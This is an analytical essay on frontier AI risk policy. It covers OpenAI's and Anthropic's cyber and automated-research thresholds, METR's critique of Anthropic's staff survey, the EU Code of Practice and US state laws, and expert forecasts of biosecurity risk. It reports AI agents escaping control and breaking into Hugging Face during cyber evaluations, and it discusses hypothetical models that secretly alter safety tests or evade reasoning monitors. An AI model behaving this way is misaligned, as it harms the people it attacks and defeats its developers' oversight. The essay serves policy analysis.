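OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyber capability in February 2026, when it gave GPT-5.3-Codex that rating as a precaution. Axios reported that in August the company slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out Critical capabilities. On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the first of its models to reach that level, and said only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. The version it released more widely refuses advanced hacking requests.

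OpenAI went from its first High rating to its first Critical one in about seven months, which left little time to develop safeguards that the 2025 framework had not yet specified. Tracking the capability also did not prevent the Hugging Face incident, because nobody was monitoring the model that escaped. Once a model reaches a threshold, the company still has to apply the safeguards wherever the model is running, including in its own tests.

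### Why Anthropic left cyberattacks off its list

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which was in effect at the time of the incidents, has no threshold for cyberattacks. The company's criteria for choosing which risks to model suggest several reasons.

Past cyberattacks have not reached OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, and Anthropic's threshold is higher. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the American think tank IAPS, names WannaCry and NotPetya, both from 2017, among the most damaging attacks of the past decade. A common estimate of NotPetya's cost is about $10 billion. Anthropic cites an estimate of COVID-19's cost in the United States that is about 1,600 times as large.

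Another reason is that defenders can use the same skill. When Anthropic explained in February why it prioritizes novel biological weapons, it said it was hard to imagine AI-assisted countermeasures outweighing the risks, "unlike in some other domains such as cyberoffense". A model that finds a flaw in a program can help the program's developer fix it, and the fix can reach millions of computers faster than millions of people could be protected from a new virus.

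Recent models find software flaws on a large scale. According to IAPS, Opus 4.6 found more than 500 in publicly available software, and Anthropic reports that Mythos has found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing to help secure critical software before attackers could use similar models.

Cyberattacks also tend to give more warning, which lowers their priority under Anthropic's criteria. They happen constantly and vary in size, so companies and governments can learn from the small ones. Anthropic describes this summer's incidents as "valuable warning shots".

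These are reasonable grounds for ranking cyberattacks below a pandemic, but they are not enough to decide whether to leave cyberattacks out. Expected damage depends on frequency as well as size. One attack as costly as NotPetya every year would have the same expected financial cost as a 1 in 1,600 annual chance of another COVID-19. This comparison leaves out deaths, which would make the pandemic much worse, but it shows that frequent smaller disasters can matter under Anthropic's first criterion.

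The argument about defence is also uncertain. Finding a flaw does not fix it, and many organisations install fixes slowly. WannaCry exploited a flaw for which Microsoft had released a fix about two months earlier. Defenders also used to set back operations like the Russian-speaking espionage group's by learning to detect their tools. In its September threat report, Anthropic says that AI has shifted the burden back to defenders, because agents can now rework the tools automatically. It adds that capable attackers could do this faster than defenders can respond, "at least in theory". If so, attackers may have the advantage until software makers have fixed the worst flaws, and defence may win after that.

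### The objection after July

Mowshowitz finds it odd that Anthropic still excludes cyberattacks. He understands the argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks the company needs to deal with them in practice.

ai.rud.is makes the same objection under the heading "Cyber Has No Chapter". The post argues that offensive cyber capability drove more of the changes in the August risk report than anything else, even though Anthropic gives it no rating. It affected the misalignment rating, the monitoring of internal use, how long Anthropic keeps customers' data, and the company's defences against people who try to copy its models' abilities.

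Anthropic left cyberattacks off the list but still treats the capability as dangerous. According to the same post, it kept Mythos 5 from general release because tests showed a large increase in offensive skill. It later released Fable 5, the same model with broader filters. Anthropic has also tightened the rules for outside partners who test its models without cyber safeguards.

But the list determines what Anthropic has to explain in public. For known biological weapons, it describes who might attack, what its models could contribute, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains. It gives no equivalent assessment of cyberattacks. Outsiders can read about individual operations in the threat report, but they cannot check an overall argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, because Anthropic has not had to make one.

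Cyberattacks can also contribute to the threats that are on the list. The criminal who attacked about 30 AI companies wanted access to an unreleased Claude model. If someone like that succeeded, a person trying to make a biological weapon might get a capable model without filters. A misaligned model might also need hacking skills to copy itself out of the company. Anthropic already counts indirect harm of this kind when it assesses sabotage, and the same reasoning applies to cyberattacks on AI developers.

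Anthropic's misalignment pathways include a model's escape, and its security programme aims to prevent theft, so it could argue that it already covers these routes. That argument is fairly good for attacks on Anthropic itself, but it does not cover a customer who uses Claude to attack a hospital, a power company or another AI developer.

### When a test for one pathway opens the other

Anthropic's breaches happened while the company was measuring models' hacking skill. Developers do this partly to find out how much a model could help an attacker, and they turn off the filters that would stop a malicious user so that the measurement is accurate. Anthropic found that the filters on Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth, so turning off protection against misuse had also removed a safeguard against models acting unasked.

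Safeguards against models acting unasked can also fail to stop misuse. Isolating a test environment does not stop a criminal who uses a released model through a stolen account, and training a model to respect boundaries may not help if the user convincingly claims to have permission. Opus 4.7 became much less likely to attack when it saw evidence that the attack was unauthorised, but an attacker would supply evidence that it was authorised.

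The espionage campaign and the breaches at Hugging Face and elsewhere happened less than a year apart. The attackers by then included spies, thieves, an activist and agents trying to understand a scoring system, and all of them used the same skill. A threat model would need to include both human attackers and misaligned models to cover all these cases.

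## AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind treat automated AI research as a threat in its own right, although helping to build a better model does no direct harm. They do so because the better model may also be better at hacking, designing weapons or deceiving people, and it will arrive sooner.

### Less time to prepare for other dangers

Most defences do not speed up when AI research does. Suppose that in four years, at today's pace, models will be able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and that governments need three years to prepare. Governments would then be ready a year early. If AI progress doubles in speed, models gain this ability after two years and governments are ready a year late, even though the weapon and the attacker are the same. As Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* explains, a burst of progress would cut the time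 available for dealing with every AI risk.

Anthropic has more specific fears about the balance of power and about models with dangerous goals. For example, an authoritarian government with a lead in AI might use its models to extend that lead, then develop weapons and surveillance that no other country could match. According to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), Google DeepMind worries that someone could misuse a model that speeds up AI research to build or spread other powerful AI systems unsafely.

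Anthropic thinks the stakes of automated research could be several times higher than those of any other threat on its list. In February, its best guess was that this was the threat most likely to transform the world, but its staff had not agreed on a probability. The company said only that effects on this scale were "at least plausible" once AI could do nearly everything human researchers do.

Outside opinion is divided. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held an expert workshop on the subject in July 2025. It reports that some observers expect full automation and a loss of human understanding and control, while others see AI research tools as a mundane extension of existing software. The think tank IFP concluded in August 2026 that evidence supports rapid progress towards full automation, but that the resulting acceleration and its risks are less well understood. Mowshowitz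 objects that Anthropic's scenarios require something to go wrong, such as a model acquiring dangerous goals, whereas he expects a disaster by default if AI takes over AI research.

### When the developer is the laboratory

As with dual-use biology, the harm comes from what people or models later do with the results. But the developer does the AI research itself, so it knows which experiments its models run and how good the next model is. It can test that model before anyone else uses it, and it can slow down or stop the research.

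AI developers have a conflict of interest because they benefit from the AI research they are supposed to restrain. A company that slows its own research may lose its lead, which is a bigger sacrifice than losing a customer by blocking a risky biology project. If the danger is concentration of power, the company itself may be the one gaining power.

### What Anthropic's threshold measures

In April 2026, Anthropic clarified in its log of changes that the threshold is AI doubling the pace of progress in capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. When the company surveyed 16 of its technical staff about Opus 4.6, the median estimate was that the model had doubled productivity. If the threshold had been about productivity, Anthropic might already have reached it when the policy took effect.

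In August, Anthropic called a doubling a "potential early warning", in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. It most fears a feedback loop in which better models do better research, which produces even better models. It imagines gains in one year equivalent to using between a thousand and ten billion times as much computing power.

Suppose an ordinary year of progress is worth a tenfold increase in computing power (an invented figure). A year at double the pace would then be worth a hundredfold increase. The bottom of Anthropic's range would be three ordinary years of progress in one, and the top would be ten. The top would be far beyond the doubling threshold, but the bottom would be close enough that the warning might not come very early. Other estimates also vary widely. Transformer cites research based on interviews with AI researchers that puts the possible speedup at anywhere from two to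 20 times.

### The survey behind "very low"

In February, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low because it judged Opus 4.6 to be far from automating all of the company's AI research. Its tests gave this judgment only limited support. The model scored close to the maximum on most tasks in one set of internal research problems. On another set, a score below 0.6 would have led Anthropic to rule out that the model matched an entry-level researcher, but it scored 0.613. It did less well on a set of hard software problems, solving about 21 of 45. Anthropic also thought progress had been fairly steady over the past year, but had low confidence in that estimate.

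The main evidence was therefore the survey of 16 staff, who were asked whether Opus 4.6, with better supporting tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that no participant thought this more likely than not. Staff said that the model had plenty of "raw power" but could not manage an ambiguous task for a week and lacked the judgment to decide what to work on.

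METR's review, published in May, concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample of sixteen people was small, and the answer options were too coarse to show that the risk was very low. The lowest option covered any chance below 50%, so someone who thought there was a 40% chance would have counted as a "no".

The survey's wording could also have influenced the answers. According to METR, staff read at the start that the survey was a main input for ruling the threshold in or out. The table with the crucial question was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

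Five of the 16 participants initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic followed up with these five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, though it had only summaries of the conversations. But following up only on the worrying answers tends to bias the result toward "unlikely", because mistakes in the other answers go uncorrected. One of the five never gave a direct answer, and Anthropic counted that person as a "no".

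A larger and more neutral survey would have fixed most of these problems, but it would not have answered METR's objection that the argument left out large speed-ups short of full automation. If AI did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people chose the overall direction, progress could still become much faster. Anthropic's own recommendations for the industry covered models that "dramatically accelerate" research without fully automating it, so its February argument addressed only part of its concern.

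METR also wanted a reason to believe that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields. Anthropic had assumed this without arguing for it when it used AI research as an early proxy for those fields, though METR thought the assumption was probably right.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the fact that, after months of public use, there were no credible reports that the model had substantially automated a dangerous field. The absence of reports is better evidence against full automation than against a moderate speed-up inside one company, which outsiders might not notice.

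### August's evidence

By August, Anthropic's most concrete tests could no longer measure gains in ability, because models already got nearly everything on them right.

Mowshowitz describes CoBench, a newer Anthropic test in which models must find the underlying cause of real problems that Anthropic had already solved. Anthropic left out the problems that Mythos Preview could diagnose reliably, so the test is harder than a typical sample of the company's work.

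Mythos Preview diagnosed 54.8% of the remaining problems, Mythos 5 diagnosed 50.3%, and the unreleased Model 2 diagnosed 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. The gap is somewhat reassuring, but the test starts with problems that somebody has already noticed and solved. It therefore provides little evidence of how well a model chooses what to investigate, which staff had identified in February as one of the main weaknesses.

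In June, Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. This suggests faster research, but it is a poor measure of speed because writing code is only part of research and a model may write code that nobody would otherwise have produced. In August, Anthropic judged that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research.

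Anthropic also looked for acceleration in other fields and found much less. Mowshowitz reports that one person interviewed for the August report estimated that AI had sped up robotics research by 10%. In biotechnology, physical work was still slowing development. These are only a few people's impressions, but they support using AI research as the early proxy.

The estimates then rose quickly. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz notes that September's system card for Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.)

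### Did Anthropic cross the threshold?

In November, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation into AI research at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though people were still directing the research.

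This result does not settle whether AI alone has doubled the pace. If AI caused 60% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, for example, it alone would have raised the pace to only about 1.5. At the top of METR's interval, the same share would have raised it to about 2.1. The periods also differ, because version 3.0 of the policy used progress from 2018 to 2024 as its baseline.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that they appeared to have crossed it, but she did not present this as METR's finding.

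Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The pace of progress could still have increased much less. If half the time needed to develop a model goes on work that AI makes 12 times faster, and the other half on training runs that it does not speed up, the whole process becomes only about 1.8 times as fast. People may also overestimate how much AI helps them, which was one of METR's reasons for distrusting the February survey.

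On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company as basing this decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, stated that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card covers a single model, while the announcement concerns where the company expects its research to go.

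Acting on a forecast makes sense for an early warning because a rate of progress becomes clear only after several models. By then, the developer may be well past the point where it wanted to prepare. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a test result.

Anthropic had planned four protections for models at this threshold: ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of its AI development, systematic alignment assessments, and internal testing that finds more jailbreaks than its bug bounty does. Mowshowitz argued in August that the company was not close to completing them all, and that even all four would be inadequate. Better security might stop a hostile government from stealing a model, for example, but it would not stop Anthropic from gaining too much power or give society more time to adapt.

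Even after METR's investigation, nearly all the evidence comes from Anthropic, which used its own version of the benchmark index and redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. The acceleration is clearest in unreleased models. Mowshowitz says that, based on the public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing data may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities research more than safety research. An estimate of overall speed cannot answer that question either. If both doubled in speed, developers would fall less far behind on misalignment than if only capabilities research sped up, but governments would still have half as long to prepare.

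### Speeding up rivals

Anthropic's progress can also help companies that take fewer precautions. In February, Anthropic acknowledged that rivals might train their models on Claude's answers (called distillation), study its models, or learn from leaks. Anthropic's commercial success could also attract more investment to the industry and increase the supply of computing power. Mowshowitz adds that companies work harder when they are behind, and thinks this has had a large effect on OpenAI.

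Distillation is the easiest of these to guard against. Anthropic summarises the model's reasoning before showing it to users, and for Fable 5 it also rewrites much of the text between the model's actions. To test these defences, it trained other models on the resulting transcripts. According to ai.rud.is, those models gained clearly less skill in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

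Anthropic is unsure whether speeding up the industry is harmful overall. Faster progress leaves less time to study models that are capable enough to be informative but not yet dangerous, and less time to pass laws. But it might preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian governments. Advanced AI might also arrive while computing power is still relatively scarce, which would limit how suddenly AI could improve. These arguments depend on who is speeding up and what safeguards they use, so there may be no general answer.

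Anthropic defines its risk ratings in a way that leaves out the effect on rivals. The marginal rating treats a rival's dangerous model as part of the baseline, even if Anthropic helped bring it about. The absolute rating assumes that every developer has models and practices like Anthropic's, so it excludes rivals with weaker safeguards. Anthropic calls acceleration a "meaningful" caveat to its low ratings but does not rate it separately.

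The omission could be large. Suppose Anthropic causes a rival to release a poorly protected model six months earlier, and the model carries a 1% annual chance of catastrophe until better defences are ready on a fixed date. The extra six months would add about half a percentage point to the chance of catastrophe, even if Anthropic's own models were perfectly safe.

Keeping a model private makes it harder for rivals to copy, which Mowshowitz suggests as one possible reason Anthropic did not release Model 2. Anthropic told Axios only that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release. Its staff used Model 2 heavily, so the model still sped up work inside the company, while withholding it left the public with less evidence of how quickly AI was improving.

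## The risks that EU and US state law require developers to assess

Anthropic decides what its risk ratings measure, so it was free to leave out its effect on rivals. The European Union and three American states now limit such freedom by listing risks that developers must assess. Developers still choose how to test for those risks and, for the most part, how much risk to accept.

### The EU's Code of Practice

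The EU's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". As MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* explains, this means a risk that significantly affects the EU market and can spread widely, such as harm to public health, security or fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

That definition is too broad to tell a developer what to test. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, is more specific. A developer that signs it must always assess four risks:

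- Weapons: the model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, for instance by making weapons much easier to build.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

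This list is longer than many developers' own lists. When METR compared twelve voluntary policies in December 2025, only Google DeepMind's and Nvidia's covered manipulation. The policy of G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, listed only biological weapons and cyberattacks.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, starting from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Future of Life Institute's online edition of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* includes examples such as major accidents, damage to public mental health and concentration of power. Signatories list the risks their model might create, using outside research, past incidents and near misses, and information from the EU's AI Office, then decide which are systemic.

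A systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. Speed and irreversibility strengthen the case for including a risk, but neither is required. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, by contrast, tracks a risk only if the harm would be instantaneous or irremediable. The Code treats the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk, but does not include it among the four risks that every signatory must assess.

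For each risk it identifies, the developer writes scenarios, tests the model, works out how the harm could happen and estimates the risk. It has to finish this before putting the model on the market. For each of the four mandatory risks, it also has to define measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached.

OpenAI uses measurability to decide which risks to track, whereas the Code requires measurement after a risk is on the list. A signatory therefore cannot drop manipulation just because nobody knows how to test for it well. But requiring a measurable tier does not create a good test, so a developer might comply by measuring something convenient that is a poor indicator of the danger.

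### How the Code relates to the AI Act

The Code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign it must still meet the AI Act's obligations and show in some other way that it has done so. The European Commission says it will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code. Following it is not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act.

The Commission's powers to enforce these rules took effect on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, order a developer to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For models already on the market when the rules began to apply in August 2025, enforcement starts in August 2027, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of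 Practice now available* (2025).

The experts who led drafting of the safety chapter warned that enforcement would need far more staff. They wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 developers, but expected that hundreds of models could exceed the Act's computing threshold within a few years.

### California's definition of catastrophic risk

*California SB 53* (2025) is narrower. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines by the size of the harm and by what the model does.

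The harm must be the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the developer, by working on, using or releasing the model, will "materially contribute" to that harm. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one thing on a short list.

| Subject | EU Code | California's SB 53 |
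|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents | Giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing such a weapon |
| Cyberattacks | Enabling large-scale attacks, whoever directs them | Carrying out an attack without meaningful human oversight |
| Loss of control | People cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down the model | The model evades the control of its developer or user |
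| Manipulation | One of the four risks | Not on the list |
| Other crimes | No separate item | Acts without meaningful human oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did them |

The threshold of more than 50 deaths is low compared with the thousands in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but the damage must come from a single incident. If a model helped 40 people carry out separate attacks that each killed 30, the 1,200 deaths would not meet the threshold.

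The cyberattack item also might not cover attacks that people supervise. People chose the targets and made key decisions in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, so a similar attack might fall outside the definition even if it caused $2 billion in damage. The EU's category would clearly cover such an attack if it was large and sophisticated enough.

One of SB 53's three exceptions covers information that is already publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model like those the law covers. A developer therefore cannot excuse a dangerous answer because a rival's chatbot gives the same one. This is stricter than measuring a model's marginal risk relative to competitors' models.

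Another exception covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute. For example, if a chemical plant uses a model to write maintenance reports and a fault in unrelated software causes an explosion, the developer does not have to count the deaths. The third exception covers lawful activity by the federal government. Under a separate provision, a fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage. Legislators added several of these limits while amending the bill, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

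The law also makes some voluntary promises enforceable. A large developer that doesn't follow its own published framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. It can change the framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum fine is small for a company with billions of dollars in revenue.

### Where New York and Illinois differ

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, follow the Californian model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois definitions and thresholds as close to those in California and New York. SB 315 likewise sets the casualty threshold at more than 50 people. The states differ mainly in how they oversee developers.

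New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the act lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make rules. That could let New York add detail without passing another law. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

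New York also exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The exemption covers universities that study or build models, but not a company whose model a university uses for biology. SB 53 has no such exemption.

Illinois' law takes effect on the same day as New York's and has the same maximum fines. It is the first of the three to require independent audits, which begin in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. An auditor could check a developer's evidence instead of relying on its published summary.

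The Illinois bill would also require developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### A novice, an escaped agent and a published method

Three cases show how much the definitions cover. New York and Illinois would probably treat these cases much as California does, because the three states' definitions are so similar.

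| Case | EU Code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A model helps a novice make a biological weapon | Yes, as a weapons risk | Yes, if the help is expert-level and the information is not already public |
| An agent escapes its developer's control | Yes, as loss of control | Yes, if the escape could foreseeably lead to harm above the threshold |
| A model speeds up published research that a stranger later misuses | Arguable | Probably not |

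Helping a novice build a weapon is the risk these laws most clearly cover. The EU's weapons category includes making it much easier for malicious people to build a weapon, which is close to what developers call uplift. There is some doubt about California's law because it has an exception for public information. If a model arranges scattered public facts into a working plan, the plan itself may not count as public. Working out why a particular experiment failed is more clearly outside the exception, since no website contains that answer.

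Both definitions also cover an escaped agent. California requires large developers to manage the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and to send the state regular summaries of their assessments. California's definition is harder to apply to slow sabotage. Suppose a model secretly alters a safety test, and three years later the company's next model causes a disaster. The first model arguably evaded its developer's control, but it is unclear whether the altered test and the disaster count as a single incident.

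California's duty to report incidents is narrower than its duty to assess risks. A developer must report a loss of control that kills or injures someone. It may also have to report an escape that hurts nobody if the model deceived it to get around controls or monitoring and this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so the duty to report a similar incident would probably depend on whether the agents had deceived their developer.

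The published research is the difficult case. If a stranger used the vaccine laboratory's published method to make a weapon that killed hundreds of people, the number of deaths would meet SB 53's threshold, and a model can "materially contribute" to deaths without being the only cause.

This case is hard to fit within the listed conduct because the model gave expert-level help with a vaccine project rather than a weapon, and the attacker may never have used a model. A lawyer could argue that the model assisted in creating the weapon because the weapon depended on the method. This reading is strained, and the risk would also have to be foreseeable and material. A developer can foresee that someone might misuse virology research, but not which paper they would use or when.

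Publication weakens the case further. If the attacker asks a model to explain the method after it has appeared in a journal, the exception for public information probably applies. A model could therefore help produce dangerous knowledge that the law later treats as public. The exception would not cover new help, such as adapting the method to a particular virus.

The EU Code can be read more broadly, because it does not require the model to help the attacker directly or the first user to intend harm. If many laboratories used a model for research and their papers made weapons much easier to design, the model would arguably have enabled attacks. One could object that "enabling" implies a closer connection, since the laboratory, the journal and the attacker each made their own decisions between the model's use and the attack. It would also be hard to show that the risk is specific to the most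 advanced capabilities if an older model could have produced the same method.

Even if the case falls outside the weapons category, a signatory should consider it when looking for other risks to public health. But the signatory is the first to judge whether the risk is systemic, and the AI Office would need reasons to disagree.

If a laboratory uses a model to make a virus more transmissible for legitimate research and the virus escapes, the EU's weapons category covers the accident, but SB 53 probably doesn't, because its list mentions only weapons.

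### Responsibility for an indirect contribution

If these definitions included the vaccine case, developers would have to assess the risk but would not have to compensate the victims. Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer for missing documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents or breaches of its own framework, but not for the catastrophe itself.

SB 53 leaves duties under other laws in place, so victims could still sue under those laws. They would have to persuade a court that the developer's contribution mattered even though other people chose to publish the method and build the weapon. This would be difficult if the developer had no reason to suspect the laboratory.

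A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would make such a claim harder. It would protect developers from liability for "critical harms" that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they met conditions such as publishing a safety protocol. In the vaccine case, a developer that met the conditions would almost certainly be protected. It might also be protected in some cases of direct misuse, if its filters failed because the developer was careless but not reckless.

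### How OpenAI and Anthropic responded

OpenAI wrote one document, the Frontier Governance Framework, for both the EU Code and SB 53, and kept its Preparedness Framework to describe its own approach. The Frontier Governance Framework covers the EU's four risks and includes California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

The cyber and biological tiers closely match OpenAI's existing High and Critical thresholds. The larger change is that the legal framework has tiers for loss of control, while the Preparedness Framework lists undermining safeguards only as a Research Category. A model reaches the second of three tiers if it can do complex work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its written reasoning. It reaches the third if monitoring can no longer rule out that it is evading human control. OpenAI calls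 most of these tiers exploratory.

Because of the law, OpenAI also put manipulation back on its list of risks. OpenAI says it is at an early stage in assessing this risk and prefers to monitor models after release instead of testing them beforehand. The public summary of its EU framework defines no levels of manipulation ability, although manipulation is one of the four risks for which the Code requires measurable tiers. The AI Office may have seen more detail than the summary includes.

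Anthropic does not use legal definitions of catastrophic risk in its Responsible Scaling Policy. In its February report, the company explained that it uses the term in its plain meaning and handles the thresholds in laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. This lets it focus its risk reports on the largest dangers without changing its priorities whenever a legislature sets a new threshold.

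But the two standards can differ widely. If a Claude model attacked a power company without human oversight and caused $2 billion in property damage, the attack would meet California's definition but fall well short of the global destabilization that Anthropic has in mind. Cyberattacks are not among the four threats in Anthropic's risk reports, so readers have to look in its compliance documents to learn how it manages this risk.

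## Forecasts of harm at given levels of capability

The EU Code and the state laws specify which risks developers should assess, but not how much harm to expect once a model reaches a given level of capability. Several research groups have tried to estimate this, mostly by asking experts. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also uses expert judgment to estimate the risks of power plants.

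### The chance of an epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again, assuming that AI had reached certain levels of ability or that companies and governments had adopted certain protections.

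| Assumption | Median expert's probability for 2028 | Roughly | Expected deaths if the epidemic kills 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 1 in 333 | 300 |
| A model matches the top team of experts on a virology test | 1.5% | 1 in 67 | 1,500 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus | 1.25% | 1 in 80 | 1,250 |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | 1 in 250 | 400 |

A model that matches the virologists is therefore associated with a fivefold rise in annual risk, an increase of 1.2 percentage points. That increase adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year, or 120,000 if the epidemic kills ten million people. If the risk stayed at the higher level for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 14%, compared with 3% at the baseline.

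The safeguards figure belongs to the influenza scenario, so it can't be compared with the 1.5%. There, the safeguards remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI adds, or almost 90%. But for the safeguards to work this well, companies would have to prevent jailbreaks and keep the weights of frontier models private, and major economies would have to make DNA suppliers screen their customers and orders. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that some developers are about to release models with similar biological abilities and open weights, which anyone can download and run without the developer's protections. If they do, the 0.4% forecast will no longer apply.

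The forecasts also don't isolate the model's effect. A forecaster who imagines AI matching top virologists by early 2026 may also imagine faster progress in laboratory robots or protein-design software, and raise the estimate for those reasons.

### How the forecasts have turned out

Most participants expected no model to match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025, within months of the survey. Forecasters probably also expected it to take until the 2030s for models to reach another ability in the study, answering long written questions about biological threats. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks models have likely reached that one too.

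When the Forecasting Research Institute later surveyed 77 people in connection with the laboratory trial of 153 novices, their median estimate of the risk for 2028 was still 0.3%, not the 1.5% or so we might have expected. This was although the survey also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage without killing 100,000 people. The second group included more generalist forecasters, but generalists and experts had given similar answers in the first study, so this probably isn't the whole explanation. Some forecasters may not have known about o3's result, and others may have decided that a test score meant less than it had seemed to when it was hypothetical.

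Forecasters had expected AI models to help novices far more than they did. In the laboratory trial, 5.2% of novices with AI models completed the core tasks. Virologists were the least accurate group, with a median forecast of 40%. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, expected 16%. When 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell to 0.2%.

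Forecasters expected models to acquire expert knowledge later than they did, and expected novices to make use of it sooner than they did. A developer who relied on the experts' dates would have prepared for expert-level virology at least five years late. One who assumed that high scores would quickly lead to successful laboratory work would have overestimated the danger from novices in 2025.

Estimates of cyber ability have also been too low. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the UK AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened this to 4.7 months, and then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded the new trend. Over a year, capabilities would grow about 2.8 times at the first rate and about 5.9 times at the second,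 so a plan based on the first would have been out of date within months.

The forecasters in the laboratory survey now expect slow progress. Their median prediction is that if someone repeated the trial, 7% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks in 2026 and 11% in 2030. They would worry much more if the success rate were 50%, in which case they put the risk of an outbreak at 1.3%.

### Calculating the damage from cyberattacks

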